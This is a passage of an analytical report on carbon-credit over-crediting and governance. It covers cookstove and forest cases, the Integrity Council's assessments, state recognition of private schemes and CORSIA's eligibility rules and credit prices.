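Over-crediting also occurs outside tropical forests and outside private programmes. Probst and colleagues combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects, which had received almost a billion credits, about a fifth of all credits issued. They estimated that less than 16 percent of the projects' credits represented real emission reductions.

| Project type | Share of credits that were real |
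|---|---|
| Destroying HFC-23, a waste gas from making refrigerants | 68% |
| Avoided deforestation | 25% |
| Destroying sulphur hexafluoride, an industrial gas | 16% |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11% |
| Wind power in China | No significant reduction |
| Improved forest management in the United States | No significant reduction |

The estimate counts the last two types as zero. This may be too harsh, because a study can miss a small effect.

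The reasons for over-crediting differ by project type. Chinese wind farms earned most of their money by selling electricity, so credit revenue rarely determined whether they were built. American landowners could earn credits if their forests held more carbon than the regional average, and many who enrolled had been logging less than average for decades, so they could sell credits without changing anything. Some chemical plants produced more waste gas once they could earn credits by destroying it.

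Most of the wind and waste-gas projects came under the Kyoto Protocol's mechanisms, and the American forest credits followed rules written by California's air regulator. Governments set the rules in both cases, so private control of a programme cannot fully explain over-crediting.

### Cookstoves and the C-Quest case

A cookstove project gives households a stove that burns less wood or charcoal, and earns credits for the fuel saved. *Pervasive over-crediting from cookstove offset methodologies* (Gill-Wiehl, Kammen and Haya, 2024) recalculated the savings of 51 projects in 25 countries. These projects had produced 40 percent of the credits issued under the methods it studied. The paper estimated that they had received 9.2 times as many credits as their fuel savings justified.

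Developers' largest error was to overestimate how much of the wood came from forests that were not regrowing. If new trees replace the ones people burn, they reabsorb much of the carbon, so saving that wood does little for the climate.

They also overestimated how much people used the stoves:

| | Projects' reports | Independent research |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed stoves in use | 86% | 58% |
| Meals cooked on the new stove | 98% | 52% |
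| Meals also involving the old stove | 2% | 68% |

The projects' figures came mostly from surveys. Under one method, projects asked households whether they had used the new stove in the past week or month, and counted a yes as full-time use for a year or two, with a deduction if the household had also used its old stove. People who have received a stove from a project may tell its surveyors what they think the surveyors want to hear.

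A randomised trial in India, summarised by Probst and colleagues, avoided this problem by measuring fuel use. Researchers gave an approved stove to 96 of 187 households and found no significant difference in how much wood the two groups burned. Forty percent of the households with the new stove still used their old one.

Direct measurement can produce much better credits. Gill-Wiehl and colleagues estimated that a Gold Standard method that tracks fuel with meters or sales records over-credited by only 1.5 times. Roth, Masera and colleagues (2024), in *Excluding poorest is not the answer to over-crediting*, agree that many cookstove projects claim too much, but oppose reforms that would leave out the poorest households. A rule requiring meters could exclude these households, because gas, electricity and ethanol are easier to meter than firewood that a family collects itself.

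A criminal case involving C-Quest Capital, which distributed stoves in Africa and Asia, also centred on survey data. The company's founder, Ken Newcombe, had chaired the VCS working group on land use and later sat on Verra's board. In 2024 the company, under new management, disclosed that some of its projects had received too many credits, and Verra suspended those projects.

That October, federal prosecutors in New York charged Newcombe and another former executive with fraud. They alleged that the two took part in a scheme to manipulate survey results, obtain millions of undeserved credits and use the inflated figures to attract an investment of more than $100 million. The former chief operating officer pleaded guilty. Prosecutors declined to charge the company, which had reported the misconduct and cooperated. The company paid a $1 million penalty to the American commodities regulator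 in a separate settlement.

Falsified survey results are a separate problem from the one Gill-Wiehl and colleagues measured, because their estimate does not depend on anyone having lied. But both problems show how much a project's income could depend on answers that the developer's own staff collected.

### Kariba

The Kariba project began in 2011 and covers about 785,000 hectares of northern Zimbabwe. South Pole, a Swiss company that was one of the largest sellers of offsets, sold the project's credits to well-known international brands.

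In 2023 journalists reported that deforestation in the Kariba project's reference area had been far lower than the developers had predicted, and that South Pole's own analysts had noticed. The project had nevertheless earned credits based on the original prediction for about a decade. Reporters also questioned how much of the money had reached local people. That October South Pole ended its contract with the project's owner, and Verra stopped issuing credits to the project and began a review. South Pole's chief executive stepped down the next month. Zimbabwe's government had meanwhile claimed a share of carbon revenues.

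The Kariba project shows how over-crediting can build up after an auditor approves a baseline. Verra let projects keep the same baseline for ten years, and developers had little reason to request an earlier revision that would reduce their income.

### The fall of the market

Buyers spent roughly $1.9 billion on voluntary credits in 2022. Swinfield and colleagues report that the controversy over forest credits helped cut the market's value by more than $1.1 billion in 2023, and that the market shrank again in 2024. Retirements fell much less than trading did, probably because many companies kept using credits they had already bought. The research cannot have caused the whole slump, since companies were also cutting costs at the time.

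Verra's chief executive, David Antonioli, announced his resignation in May 2023, four months after the newspaper investigation, without publicly giving a reason. Verra had losses in 2024 and 2025. West and colleagues (2025) write in *Demystifying voluntary carbon credits* that the findings led to lawsuits and new disclosure rules in several jurisdictions.

Cheap credits had also misled buyers about the cost of forest protection. At the combined ratio of 10.7 credits per tonne avoided, a company that paid $5 for a credit paid about $54 for each tonne.

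Lower demand hurts effective projects too. Julia Jones, who worked on the Swinfield study, said in the University of Cambridge's *Carbon credits have enabled vital protection of tropical forests* that projects with bad credits are not necessarily bad projects. Most of the 44 projects seem to have slowed deforestation. With accurate baselines, they would have far fewer credits to sell, so they would need much higher prices or other funding to keep paying for the same protection.

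## Bodies that set rules for the standard-setters

After the scandals of 2023, companies buying carbon credits had reason to check the programme that issued them as well as the project behind them, but few had the staff to do it. Shops had faced a similar problem two decades earlier, when they had to choose among sustainability labels that varied widely in strength. In both markets, private bodies began to judge the standard-setters.

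### ISEAL's code of good practice

FSC, MSC and several other labelling organisations founded the ISEAL Alliance in 2002, and RSPO and Bonsucro joined later. ISEAL's code of good practice covers how a scheme sets its standard, runs its audits and measures its impact, but ISEAL writes no rules on logging or fishing.

ISEAL requires a scheme to consult the public when it revises its standard and to stop any one interest group from dominating the decision, but it doesn't prescribe a voting formula. It has accepted FSC, where business holds a third of the votes; RSPO, where business holds three quarters; and MSC, which has no voting members.

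The scheme must also set competence requirements for its auditors and arrange independent oversight of them, though firms may choose and pay their own auditors. It must define its intended effects, monitor progress towards them and publish evaluations, but it can comply even if an evaluation finds no effect.

Independent evaluators check whether ISEAL's members follow its code. A member that falls short gets a deadline to fix the problem, and can lose its compliant status or its membership if it doesn't. Either loss may put off buyers and donors who look for ISEAL membership, but the scheme can go on issuing certificates. ISEAL also collects fees from the schemes it judges, so it would lose income and a well-known member if it expelled a large one.

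### The Integrity Council and its ten principles

The equivalent body for carbon credits, the Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market (ICVCM), came out of an effort to enlarge the market. Mark Carney, a former governor of the Bank of England, launched the Taskforce on Scaling Voluntary Carbon Markets for that purpose in 2020. By July 2021 it had more than 430 members from over 250 organisations, according to its *Phase II Report* (2021). Its work led to the Council, which started later that year with funding mainly from philanthropic foundations. With these grants, the Council did not depend on royalties as the MSC did, but it still needed enough labelled credits on sale for people to care about its label.

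The Council's board has 19 members, according to a meeting report from ICVCM (2026). Three are market participants and two represent Indigenous peoples and local communities. The Council treats market participants as having a conflict of interest in every assessment, so they don't vote on programmes or methods. Independent members can vote only if they first declare that they have no conflict.

In July 2023 the Council published ten Core Carbon Principles and a longer framework for applying them.

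| Subject | Principles |
|---|---|
| Governance | Effective governance; tracking of credits; transparency; independent validation and verification |
| Emissions | Additionality; permanence; robust quantification; no double counting |
| Sustainable development | Social and environmental benefits and safeguards; contribution to the transition to net zero |

A credit can carry the Council's label only after two assessments, according to ICVCM's *CCP rule architecture* (2026). The first covers the programme, including its governance and safeguards. Programmes that already qualify for the United Nations' aviation offset scheme have less to prove at this stage, according to ICVCM's *Assessment Status*. The second covers each method for calculating credits. Neither assessment covers individual projects, so a project with falsified survey data could still sell labelled credits if its auditor missed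 the fraud.

Calyx Global's *ICVCM CCP-label tracker* (2026) lists 13 approved programmes. Approval has sometimes required real changes. Plan Vivo, a programme for community land projects, was approved in July 2026 on condition that its projects use validation and verification bodies instead of individual experts.

### Which methods the Council refused

By May 2026 the Council had approved 40 methods and found that 25 did not meet its requirements, according to ICVCM's *Integrity Council announces new batch of assessment decisions*. Its most prominent refusal came in July 2024, when it rejected several renewable power methods because their tests of additionality were not reliable enough. These included ACM0002, which private programmes had taken from the Clean Development Mechanism.

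Verra then revised the additionality tools and promised to resubmit. In May 2026 the Council approved the new renewable-power method, which has a stricter financial test. Credit revenue must decisively improve a project's finances and raise them to the level an investor would require.

Suppose investors want a return of 10 percent on a wind farm. One that would earn 8 percent from electricity alone and 10.5 percent with credits could pass. One that would earn 11 percent without credits should fail, because investors would build it anyway. One that would go from 8 to 8.2 percent should also fail, because the credits add too little to change the decision. The test depends on the developer forecasting costs honestly. Credits issued before the new method cannot carry the label.

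For cookstoves, the Council refused some older methods and approved others with conditions that address the errors researchers had found. Developers must use a recognised model to estimate how much of the wood comes from forests that are not regrowing, or assume 30 percent for a limited period. They must also test how much fuel households use, or cross-check the method's default figures. S&P Global (2025) notes that the conditions on wood could reduce the credits each project receives.

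The Council also sent back a method from Architecture for REDD+ Transactions (ART), a programme that credits whole countries or provinces for protecting forests. The method rewards places that have a lot of forest and little clearing. The Council wanted evidence that emissions in these places would otherwise rise far above past levels, since without that rise they could earn credits for preventing clearing that was not going to happen. ART had already issued 58.4 million credits under this method, and none qualifies for the label.

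These refusals don't cover every weak method, because programmes choose what to submit. Verra withheld its older avoided-deforestation methods, S&P Global reported, so the Council never ruled on the methods examined in most of the over-crediting studies. Credits from methods it refused or never assessed can still be sold without the label.

### Two experts resign over forest credits

In November 2024 the Council approved three newer methods for REDD+. One is Verra's map-based method, VM0048, and the other two credit whole jurisdictions. The Council said the three methods would reduce the risk of over-crediting, according to Energy Connects' *Key Carbon Body Approves New Standards For Nature Offsets*.

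Bloomberg's *Resignations at Carbon Oversight Body Raise Quality Concerns* (2024) reported that two members of the Council's expert panel, Lambert Schneider and Juerg Fuessler, had resigned over the issue. Schneider had co-chaired the panel, and his employer, the German research organisation Oeko-Institut, was a founding member of the Council. Schneider resigned in September 2024, before the decision. Fuessler (2024) wrote that the market could receive millions of labelled credits from activities that were "non-additional, significantly over-credited, and of low permanence".

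They and two other experts set out their reasons in Oeko-Institut's *The ICVCM approval of three REDD methodologies presents risks to the integrity*. Under the Council's framework, a method must be unlikely to overestimate reductions, and a project must be very unlikely to overestimate them by a lot. All three methods assume that deforestation will continue at its average rate over the past five or ten years. The experts tested this assumption on 54 tropical countries, using deforestation rates from 2007–2016 to predict those for 2017–2022. Actual deforestation was 23 percent of the prediction in Uganda and 213 percent in Cameroon.

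With Uganda's baseline, a programme could have claimed a 77 percent reduction without changing anything. Cameroon's baseline was too low, but the experts did not expect such errors to cancel out, because a jurisdiction with falling deforestation has a good reason to join, while one with rising deforestation may earn too few credits to cover its costs. The Council's board acknowledged that baselines could be too high where deforestation was falling.

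The experts also objected that ART's protection against later losses was too weak. Three of the four jurisdictions that had submitted monitoring reports put only 5 percent of their credits into the buffer, and a country could leave ART without having to make up for losses after its crediting period. In Mozambique's Zambézia province, rising deforestation in 2021 and 2022 had wiped out all the reductions counted under an earlier World Bank programme.

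The Council replied in *All perspectives round the table* that its board had considered these concerns and that disagreement was part of a healthy process. A spokesperson told Climate Home News that some of the risks were unlikely to matter because of outside factors such as global deforestation trends. This is a weak answer to an argument about differences between countries, because a global average can stay level while Uganda's baseline is four times too high.

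Verra pointed out that only four of 26 experts had dissented and called their criticisms "at times flawed and inaccurate". But some of the other 22 may have disagreed without saying so publicly, and the board made the decision, not the experts. Climate Home News also reported that a separate working group on REDD+ had included Verra, ART and the project developer Wildlife Works. Their technical knowledge was useful, but two of them had written the methods under review.

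The experts make a strong case that the methods did not meet the Council's own test. It is less clear that rejecting them would have produced better forest credits, because the dissenters agreed that the new methods improved on the old ones. Schneider suggested a label with several tiers, which could have recognised the improvement without calling the credits high quality.

### Does the label pay?

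The Council's chief executive, Amy Merrill, said that at least 13 percent of newly issued credits carried the label by mid-2026. *CCP-Labelled Carbon Credits Jump to 13% as Buyers Willing to Pay More* cites two figures. The carbon management company CEEZER put the share at 13.1 percent, up from 9.7 percent a year earlier, and the data company AlliedOffsets put it at about 15 percent for the first half of 2026. AlliedOffsets also found that new credits from methods the Council had refused fell by 67 percent in a year. The label probably contributed, but Verra and the Gold Standard had stopped accepting most new grid-connected renewable projects outside the poorest countries before the Council existed.

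Labelled credits also sell for more, at an average premium of 19 percent since mid-2024, according to an index from the financial data company MSCI. ICVCM's *Core Carbon Principles at the heart of market transformation* cites a higher figure, "averaging up to 25%", from Calyx Global's research of February 2025. Neither figure isolates the effect of the label, since labelled credits may come from newer projects or from types that buyers already preferred.

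A 19 percent premium does little to reward accuracy. Suppose ordinary credits sell for $5 and an old method issues four of them for each tonne a project actually saves. The developer earns $20 per tonne saved. An accurate method would issue only one credit, which would sell for $5.95 with the premium. Few developers would switch for the money alone, so Verra's decision to require forest projects to move to VM0048 matters more than the premium.

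### Checking a programme after approval

Approval could become outdated when a programme changes its rules. Verra released Version 5 of the VCS in December 2025, and the Council recognised it on 2 September 2026. *Verra Wins ICVCM Approval for VCS Version 5 as Carbon Market Integrity* reports that Verra held three public consultations on the revision and received nearly 5,000 comments from about 200 respondents.

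The biggest changes concern people living in and around the projects. Developers must assess social risks, consult communities more thoroughly and agree how to share the benefits before a project starts. New projects generally have to follow Version 5 from January 2027, but some existing ones have until 2030 or later to meet its safeguards. Although Version 5 has been recognized, Verra's credits get the label only if their method is also approved.

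The Council also reviews approved programmes every year. Its first review, summarised by ICVCM (2026), ran to August 2025 and covered 91.7 million labelled credits. Staff relied on documents and public data, and carried out 13 investigations, four prompted by formal complaints. They found no systemic breach of the principles, but they could not consistently find public evidence that programmes routinely supervised their auditors. Most of the evidence showed action after something had gone wrong, such as the suspension of an auditor.

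The Council had already begun work on this problem. Between September 2025 and February 2026, it held online meetings on the oversight of auditors (ICVCM, 2026). Participants included auditors, accreditation bodies, programmes and project developers.

In May 2026 the Council consulted on how to update its framework without rewriting it, and on 23 July its board approved a system for doing so. The board can issue "interpretations" of existing requirements, a committee can issue technical notices, and staff can clarify procedure. Interpretations and technical notices can change what a programme or method must do to qualify, so the Council will normally consult the public before issuing them. It planned to hold the first consultations on specific technical rules in late 2026.

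ICVCM's *CCP Rule Architecture Public Consultation, May-June 2026* (2026) counts 32 responses, 17 of them from programmes, developers and buyers. Isometric, a carbon removal programme, wanted at least 12 months' notice of changes and no new review of methods the Council had already approved. The Climate and Energy Policy Initiative, a research organisation, warned that credits with the same label could then meet different criteria. It wanted existing holders to comply with new rules by a deadline or risk losing the label. Isometric's position would protect investors who relied on the old rules, but also methods that later evidence shows to be too generous.

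At the same July meeting, the board approved three more programmes but could not agree on three carbon removal methods. Members disagreed about how projects should account for the energy they buy and asked the committee to look at the question again before the September meeting.

### Buyers' claims and project ratings

The Voluntary Carbon Markets Integrity Initiative (VCMI) sets rules for what companies say about the credits they buy. In its 2023 code of practice, VCMI expects a company to report its emissions and set targets for cutting them before making a claim based on credits. The credits must meet the Core Carbon Principles, and an outside assurer checks the claim. These rules cover a gap the Council leaves open, because a company can use an accurate credit to support a misleading advertisement. But the company hires the assurer, much as a forest manager hires an auditor.

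Private rating firms, such as Calyx Global and MSCI, grade individual projects, so they are a useful check on the label, which applies to whole methods. Calyx Global sells its more detailed assessments to subscribers, which gives it some reason to warn buyers about bad projects. That incentive can change when ratings become part of registration. In June 2026 International Carbon Registry, an Icelandic programme, announced that every project on its registry would carry an MSCI rating (*iCR's New Integrity Stack Sets a Carbon Market First*, 2026). Compulsory ratings stop developers from hiding bad grades, but if developers pay for them, raters could face the same pressure as auditors.

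### Does the second layer only move the conflict?

The Council has less reason to be lenient than an auditor does. A developer can hire a different auditor, but a programme that fails the Council's assessment cannot get the same label from anyone else. Market participants also have no vote on assessments. The Council has improved the quality of written rules. It has refused methods with large volumes of credits, and its conditions for cookstoves and renewable power made programmes rewrite rules that had produced too many credits.

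The Council faces a different form of the same conflict when it needs supply. Its founders wanted a larger market, and a label without forest credits would have excluded one of the market's biggest sectors. This gave the board a reason to accept an improvement that fell short of its own test, though it doesn't prove that the board approved the REDD+ methods to increase volume. ISEAL has a similar problem with large members, and it has less power over them because schemes can operate without it.

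Stricter methods leave developers with fewer choices to exploit, but neither body has changed who pays the auditor. Researchers could test the Council's judgment by repeating their earlier comparisons on labelled forest projects, but VM0048 is so new that they would have little to test yet.

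## How states take private rules into public schemes

A company that ignores the Integrity Council's label breaks no law. Governments can give private rules more force by accepting a private certificate or credit as a way to meet a legal duty. The Council says some governments are already building its principles into carbon taxes and emissions trading.

Abbott and Snidal call this kind of steering "orchestration", in which a state or international organisation works through private bodies by supporting and recognising them instead of commanding them. Sometimes it only offers money, advice or praise, but it can also use its own authority, for example by making public contracts conditional on a certificate. The table lists four forms, from weakest to strongest.

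| Form | Example | If the private rule is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Austria's grant to FSC | The state wastes its grant |
| Public procurement | British timber purchases | The state buys wood from badly managed forests |
| Recognition as proof | EU biofuel rules | Bad fuel counts toward a legal target |
| Acceptance of credits for a legal duty | Carbon taxes, airline offsets | A company meets its duty without a real reduction |

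The last two are also incorporation, because compliance with the private rule counts as compliance with the public one.

Funding gives a state influence mainly at the start. Austria funded the opening of FSC's first office but did not get a vote in return. Germany's agriculture ministry helped pay for the development of International Sustainability and Carbon Certification (ISCC), a scheme for biofuels, but its certificates had no legal effect until a German federal agency recognised the scheme in 2010.

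### Britain's timber test

In 2000 the British government told its departments to look for timber from legal and sustainable sources. Departments could not insist on a single label under EU procurement law, so the government wrote its own criteria and had advisers compare the main certification schemes against them.

The advisers reported in 2004 that FSC and Canada's national standard met the criteria for both legality and sustainability. PEFC, SFI and a Malaysian scheme showed only that timber was legal. The government gave PEFC and SFI time to improve. PEFC changed its rules, including those on publishing audit summaries and consulting outside groups, and the government accepted both PEFC and SFI as proof of sustainability in 2005.

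PEFC had a clear reason to change quickly, since its members could otherwise lose public contracts. But the government had only set a minimum, so once PEFC passed the British test, departments had no reason under the policy to prefer FSC or any other scheme that exceeded it. Judge-Lord and colleagues found that SFI still required much less than FSC between 2008 and 2016, years after both had passed the test.

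Britain's first test also did not cover matters such as Indigenous land rights, because government lawyers thought procurement law ruled out social criteria. Britain added social criteria in 2010. It kept control of the definition of sustainable timber and could reassess a scheme, but left the forest standards and the audits to the private bodies.

### Biofuel certificates as legal proof

The EU's renewable energy directive of 2009 gave private certificates a stronger legal role. A biofuel could count toward national targets or receive subsidies only if it met the EU's criteria. Its greenhouse gas emissions had to be at least 35 percent lower than those of fossil fuel, a threshold that later rose, and its crop could not come from land that had been rainforest or undrained peatland in January 2008.

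Biofuel suppliers can prove that they meet the sustainability criteria in the EU's Renewable Energy Directive with a certificate from a scheme that the European Commission has recognised. National authorities must accept the certificate and cannot demand further evidence on the points it covers. The Commission recognised the first seven schemes in July 2011, including ISCC and Bonsucro EU. It added RSPO RED in 2012, but that recognition ended after its five-year term. Bonsucro EU and RSPO RED added requirements to existing private standards to match the directive.

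The Commission kept the power to set the criteria for recognition, limit how long it lasted and withdraw it. It left the auditing and the tracing of fuel to the schemes. The European Court of Auditors, which reviews EU spending and policy, reported in 2016 that the Commission had not properly checked how schemes would verify some claims and did not supervise them after recognition. A few companies controlled some of the schemes. The EU has since written common rules for the audits and given national authorities a role in supervising the auditors, though suspected fraud in waste oils has continued.

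Recognition also did little to support requirements that the directive doesn't cover. Bonsucro and RSPO have rules on labour, but a fuel supplier gets the same legal benefit from a scheme without such rules. A producer that only wants access to the EU market will probably choose the cheapest recognised certificate.

### California's second check

California lets companies in its emissions trading programme use offsets for a small part of their obligations: up to 8 percent until 2020, 4 percent from 2021 to 2025 and 6 percent from 2026. The state's Air Resources Board accredits the auditors and adopts the offset methods, several of which it adapted from those of the Climate Action Reserve.

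ACR, the Climate Action Reserve and Verra have served as registries for the programme. A registry lists the project, reviews the audit and issues a provisional credit. The Board then does its own review before exchanging the provisional credit for one that companies can use.

For up to eight years, the Board can also cancel a credit, and the company that used it normally has to replace it. In 2014 it cancelled about 89,000 credits from an Arkansas plant that had destroyed refrigerants while breaking the terms of its waste permit. The risk of having to replace credits gives buyers a reason, absent in the voluntary market, to investigate projects.

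California therefore left much less to private bodies than Britain or the EU did. But Probst and colleagues found no significant emission reductions from American forest management projects, many of which followed the state's rules. Cancellation helps when a project breaks the law or its auditor makes a large error, but not when a project correctly follows a method with a generous baseline, because the Board approved that method itself.

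### Carbon taxes that accept credits

Three countries let companies use private credits in place of part of a carbon tax, on very different terms.

| | South Africa | Colombia | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credits accepted since | 2019 | 2017 | 2024 |
| Limit | At first 5 or 10% of emissions, depending on the sector | The whole tax at first; half since a 2022 reform | 5% of taxable emissions |
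| Where projects may be | South Africa | Colombia, after a short transition | Countries that have an agreement with Singapore |
| Main public checks | A list of programmes; a state registry; no credits from activities already taxed | Conditions on dates and accredited auditors | A list of programmes and methods for each country; reductions from 2021 to 2030 only |

The limit on credits determines how much harm weak ones can do. Suppose a company emits 100,000 tonnes and only a quarter of the credits it buys are real. In Singapore it can use 5,000 credits, so 3,750 tonnes are neither taxed nor offset. Under Colombia's original rule it could use 100,000, leaving 75,000 tonnes neither taxed nor offset. The treasury also loses revenue on every tonne covered by a credit. Singapore's tax is S$45 a tonne in 2026, so a company saves money with any eligible credit that costs less.

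Colombia's rule created so much demand that local programmes, such as Cercarbono, emerged to meet it. In 2021 the campaign group Carbon Market Watch argued that two Colombian forest projects had used baselines well above the government's own estimate of deforestation, and that companies had used the projects' credits to avoid the tax. The government had checked that an accredited auditor approved the credits but left the choice of baseline to the programmes. Of the three countries, Singapore kept the most control, since it can accept a programme but reject some of its methods.

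### Trades between countries

Singapore's system relies on Article 6.2 of the Paris Agreement, which lets one country count emission reductions made in another toward its own target.

Suppose a country has promised to emit no more than 100 million tonnes in a year. A cookstove project helps bring its emissions down to 99 million, and the country sells 2 million tonnes of the project's reductions to Singapore. It must then add those 2 million back to its own accounts, which now show 101 million, so it misses its target. This entry, called a corresponding adjustment, prevents both countries from counting the same reduction.

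Article 6.2 sets rules for this accounting but leaves the quality of the reductions largely to the two governments. United Nations experts review the countries' reports, but they cannot block a trade. A government can review each project itself, as Switzerland does, or borrow a private programme's methods, auditors and registry. Borrowing is much quicker, because many governments lack the staff to write their own methods for projects ranging from stoves to rice fields.

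Under Article 6.4, by contrast, the United Nations runs its own crediting programme, the successor to the Clean Development Mechanism. A supervisory body appointed by governments approves the methods and issues the credits, and private auditors check the projects. In Green's terms, the auditors have delegated authority, whereas under Article 6.2 governments use rules that private bodies wrote on their own initiative.

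The United Nations programme has been slow to start. By April 2026 it had approved one method, for burning landfill gas, according to Verra (2026). Mandy Rambharos, Verra's chief executive and a former co-chair of the Article 6.4 negotiations, said that Verra already worked within Article 6.2 but that matching all of the Article 6.4 rules was often unnecessary. She also warned against assuming that public programmes are stricter than private ones.

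Many credits from the Clean Development Mechanism were also worthless, which supports her warning. But Verra has an interest in this argument, because it would lose much of its influence if governments accepted only credits issued by the United Nations.

### How the aviation scheme chooses programmes

The largest test of private credits in public law is the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation (CORSIA). Governments agreed on it in 2016 through the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport. Airlines must offset the sector's emissions above 85 percent of the 2019 level on routes between participating countries.

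Each year, ICAO publishes a growth factor, the share of the sector's emissions above that threshold. An airline multiplies its emissions on covered routes by this factor to find how many credits it needs. If the factor is 15 percent, an airline that emitted 10 million tonnes needs 1.5 million credits, even if it has not grown. Airlines have until 31 January 2028 to hand in credits for the first phase, which covers 2024 to 2026. About 130 countries joined that phase voluntarily. Financial Express' *India's airlines face new carbon-credit rules in 2027* (2026) counts 134 countries, including India, for the start of the next phase, and CAPA's *China to participate in CORSIA for 2027 to 2029* reports that China will also take part.

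ICAO does not issue credits itself. Programmes that do so apply to its Technical Advisory Body (TAB), where experts nominated by governments compare their rules with ICAO's criteria. The ICAO Council, made up of 36 states, decides which programmes to accept. In the first round, which ended in 2020, the Council accepted six of 14 applicants. TAB found several others too undeveloped to assess, including the American soil-carbon company Nori, and invited Thailand's national programme to apply again.

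The table shows where programmes stood in ICAO's *CORSIA Eligible Emissions Units* (2026), the list it published in April.

| Status in April 2026 | Programmes |
|---|---|
| Approved for 2024–2026 and 2027–2029 | ACR, ART, Gold Standard, Verra's VCS |
| Approved for 2024–2026 only | Climate Action Reserve, Global Carbon Council, Isometric, Thailand's Premium T-VER, two World Bank forest programmes |
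| Approved only for the 2021–2023 pilot phase | Clean Development Mechanism, China's national programme, SOCIALCARBON |

Some programmes spent years with only conditional approval. ICAO's *TAB Report* of 2024 recommended conditional approval for Cercarbono, Isometric and the two World Bank programmes. Isometric gained full approval in October 2025. One of the World Bank programmes, which had held conditional status since November 2023 according to ICAO's *TAB Recommendations* (2026), gained full approval only in April 2026. Cercarbono was still not on the list that month. ICAO reports that Cercarbono was among 25 organisations that applied in 2026 to supply credits for 2027–2029, and that in November the Council accepted TAB's latest recommendations and updated the list.

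ICAO does not accept every credit from the programmes it approves. For the first phase, a project must have started earning credits in 2016 or later, and the reductions must take place between 2021 and 2026. ICAO excludes large grid-connected renewable power projects under Verra, Gold Standard and several other programmes. It accepts credits from the Premium version of Thailand's programme but not from the standard version. It also excludes California's provisional credits, even those from an approved registry.

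ICAO is especially strict about forests. It excludes most of Verra's forest projects in developing countries if they are projected to generate more than 7,000 credits a year. The exceptions include some wetland and farmland methods, as well as projects that fit within a government's wider forest programme. The Integrity Council approved VM0048, Verra's map-based method, but ICAO does not list it as an exception.

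For 2027–2029, ICAO has added two tests aimed at over-crediting. Programmes must show with published figures that their methods set baselines below business as usual, or give equivalent protection against overestimates. Verra and Gold Standard projects also can't use a Kyoto-era tool for estimating how much wood comes from forests that are not regrowing. That estimate is behind much of the over-crediting of cookstoves.

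Programmes still approve methods, supervise auditors and review projects. They also decide which of their credits meet ICAO's conditions and mark those credits in their registries. ICAO requires programmes to report important rule changes and accepts complaints from the public, but it does not inspect individual projects.

### A signature from the host country

A credit that passes these tests still needs a letter of authorisation from the country where the project took place. In the letter, the government allows airlines to use the credit and promises not to count the reduction toward its own climate target.

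For Verra's credits, the developer must then prove that the government has reported the corresponding adjustment to the United Nations, or buy insurance in case it never does. Sylvera's *CORSIA Countdown* (2026) found that insurance had made 7.8 million of the 38 million eligible credits usable by June. Insurance protects the buyer if the host country breaks its promise, but not if the project exaggerated its reductions.

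Letters are scarce because a country that sells too many reductions may miss its own target. Sylvera, a ratings company that sells data on these credits, counted 67 published letters from 24 countries, only five of which had reported adjustments. KOKO Networks, a cooking-fuel company, never obtained a letter from Kenya, although a World Bank agency had backed its request. Brazil told Reuters in November that it had not begun authorising projects and was still completing its rules.

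By August, host countries had issued 42 letters suitable for CORSIA, covering about 72 million credits, according to CAPA's *IATA* (2026), a summary of figures from the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body. Many of these credits had not yet completed the remaining steps.

### Why the price fell during a shortage

CAPA's *IATA reports offsetting demand of up to 214m tonnes of CO2* (2026) reports that airlines could buy about 43 million eligible credits at the end of October 2026, while IATA expected first-phase demand of 169.5 to 214.8 million. The price had fallen even though supply covered only about a fifth to a quarter of expected demand.

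| Date | Eligible supply | Price per credit |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Guyana was the only supplier | $21.70 |
| December 2025 | About 17.5 million | $20.90 |
| October–November 2026 | About 43 million | $12–13 |

The earlier prices come from CAPA's *Airlines start buying CORSIA credits but need government help to boost supply* and Argus' *Viewpoint* (2025), and the latest from Reuters' *First global airline emissions scheme faces 'a litmus test'* (2026).

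Airlines have been slow to buy credits because they do not know how strictly governments will enforce the duty. By June they had used only about 400,000 credits for the first phase. ICAO cannot fine an airline, so each country must set its own penalties. Japanese airlines could lose their licence to fly, and two of them were among the first to comply. Britain has proposed a penalty of £100 a tonne. The United States has not made its airlines comply, and Sylvera estimates that demand would fall by 18 percent if all US airlines dropped out.

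Singapore Airlines and its subsidiary Scoot used 150,000 credits without facing any national penalty, so some airlines will act voluntarily. But airlines could still rush to buy credits late if more governments announce penalties. In Sylvera's scenarios, the price at the deadline ranges from $15 to $53 a credit.

### Better rules, but some weak credits

Public recognition has improved several private rules. Britain's test led PEFC to open up its audits, and Thailand got its credits into CORSIA through a stricter version of its programme. ICAO's new baseline test targets the most serious fault researchers found in carbon credits.

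A legal duty can also give developers a much stronger financial incentive than a voluntary label. Argus priced ordinary African cookstove credits at $3.15 in December 2025. If a developer used an old method that issued four credits for every tonne actually saved, it earned $12.60 per tonne. One accurate credit that qualified for CORSIA would have earned $20.90. The Integrity Council's 19 percent premium could not make up for issuing fewer credits, but the CORSIA price could. By November 2026 the CORSIA price was $12 to $13, and that advantage had almost disappeared. Buyers were also paying for a scarce government letter, so the higher price was not simply a reward for accuracy.

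Guyana's credits are a reason for caution, because ICAO accepted them without the evidence the Integrity Council wanted that emissions would otherwise have risen. For most of 2025, every eligible credit for the first phase, about 15.8 million, came from Guyana's government-run forest programme. Guyana earned them under ART's method for heavily forested places with little clearing, a method the Integrity Council sent back. Supporters reasonably argue that countries should not have to start clearing forest before anyone pays them to protect it, but an airline that uses these credits needs them to represent a real reduction.

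The shortage may add to the pressure to accept weak credits. In October 2026 ICAO joined an alliance set up by IATA to increase the supply, according to IATA's *ICAO Joins Supporting Alliance for CORSIA EEU Supply* (2026). Much of the alliance's work concerns host countries' letters, and obtaining these does not require looser methods. Still, ICAO decides which credits count and is now also working with the buyers to find more of them.

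Some governments may not accept ICAO's judgment. Sylvera, which saw a draft European Commission note with extra criteria, estimated that they would disqualify about 93.5 percent of the first-phase credits then available. Sylvera (2026) reports that the Commission's formal proposal in July 2026 would keep CORSIA in EU law until 2035 but, from 2029, also charge the EU's own carbon price on many flights leaving Europe.

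## How states limit or refuse reliance on private schemes

The EU accepts some biofuel certificates as legal proof, but it treats timber and palm oil certificates only as evidence because officials doubted they were reliable enough to satisfy a legal duty. It has also kept international credits out of its carbon market since 2021, partly because officials had doubts about the credits and partly because they wanted a higher carbon price and more investment at home. The governments of Zimbabwe, Indonesia and Malaysia instead wanted control over what happened on their own land and, in Zimbabwe's case, a share of the revenue.

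### What an importer must prove

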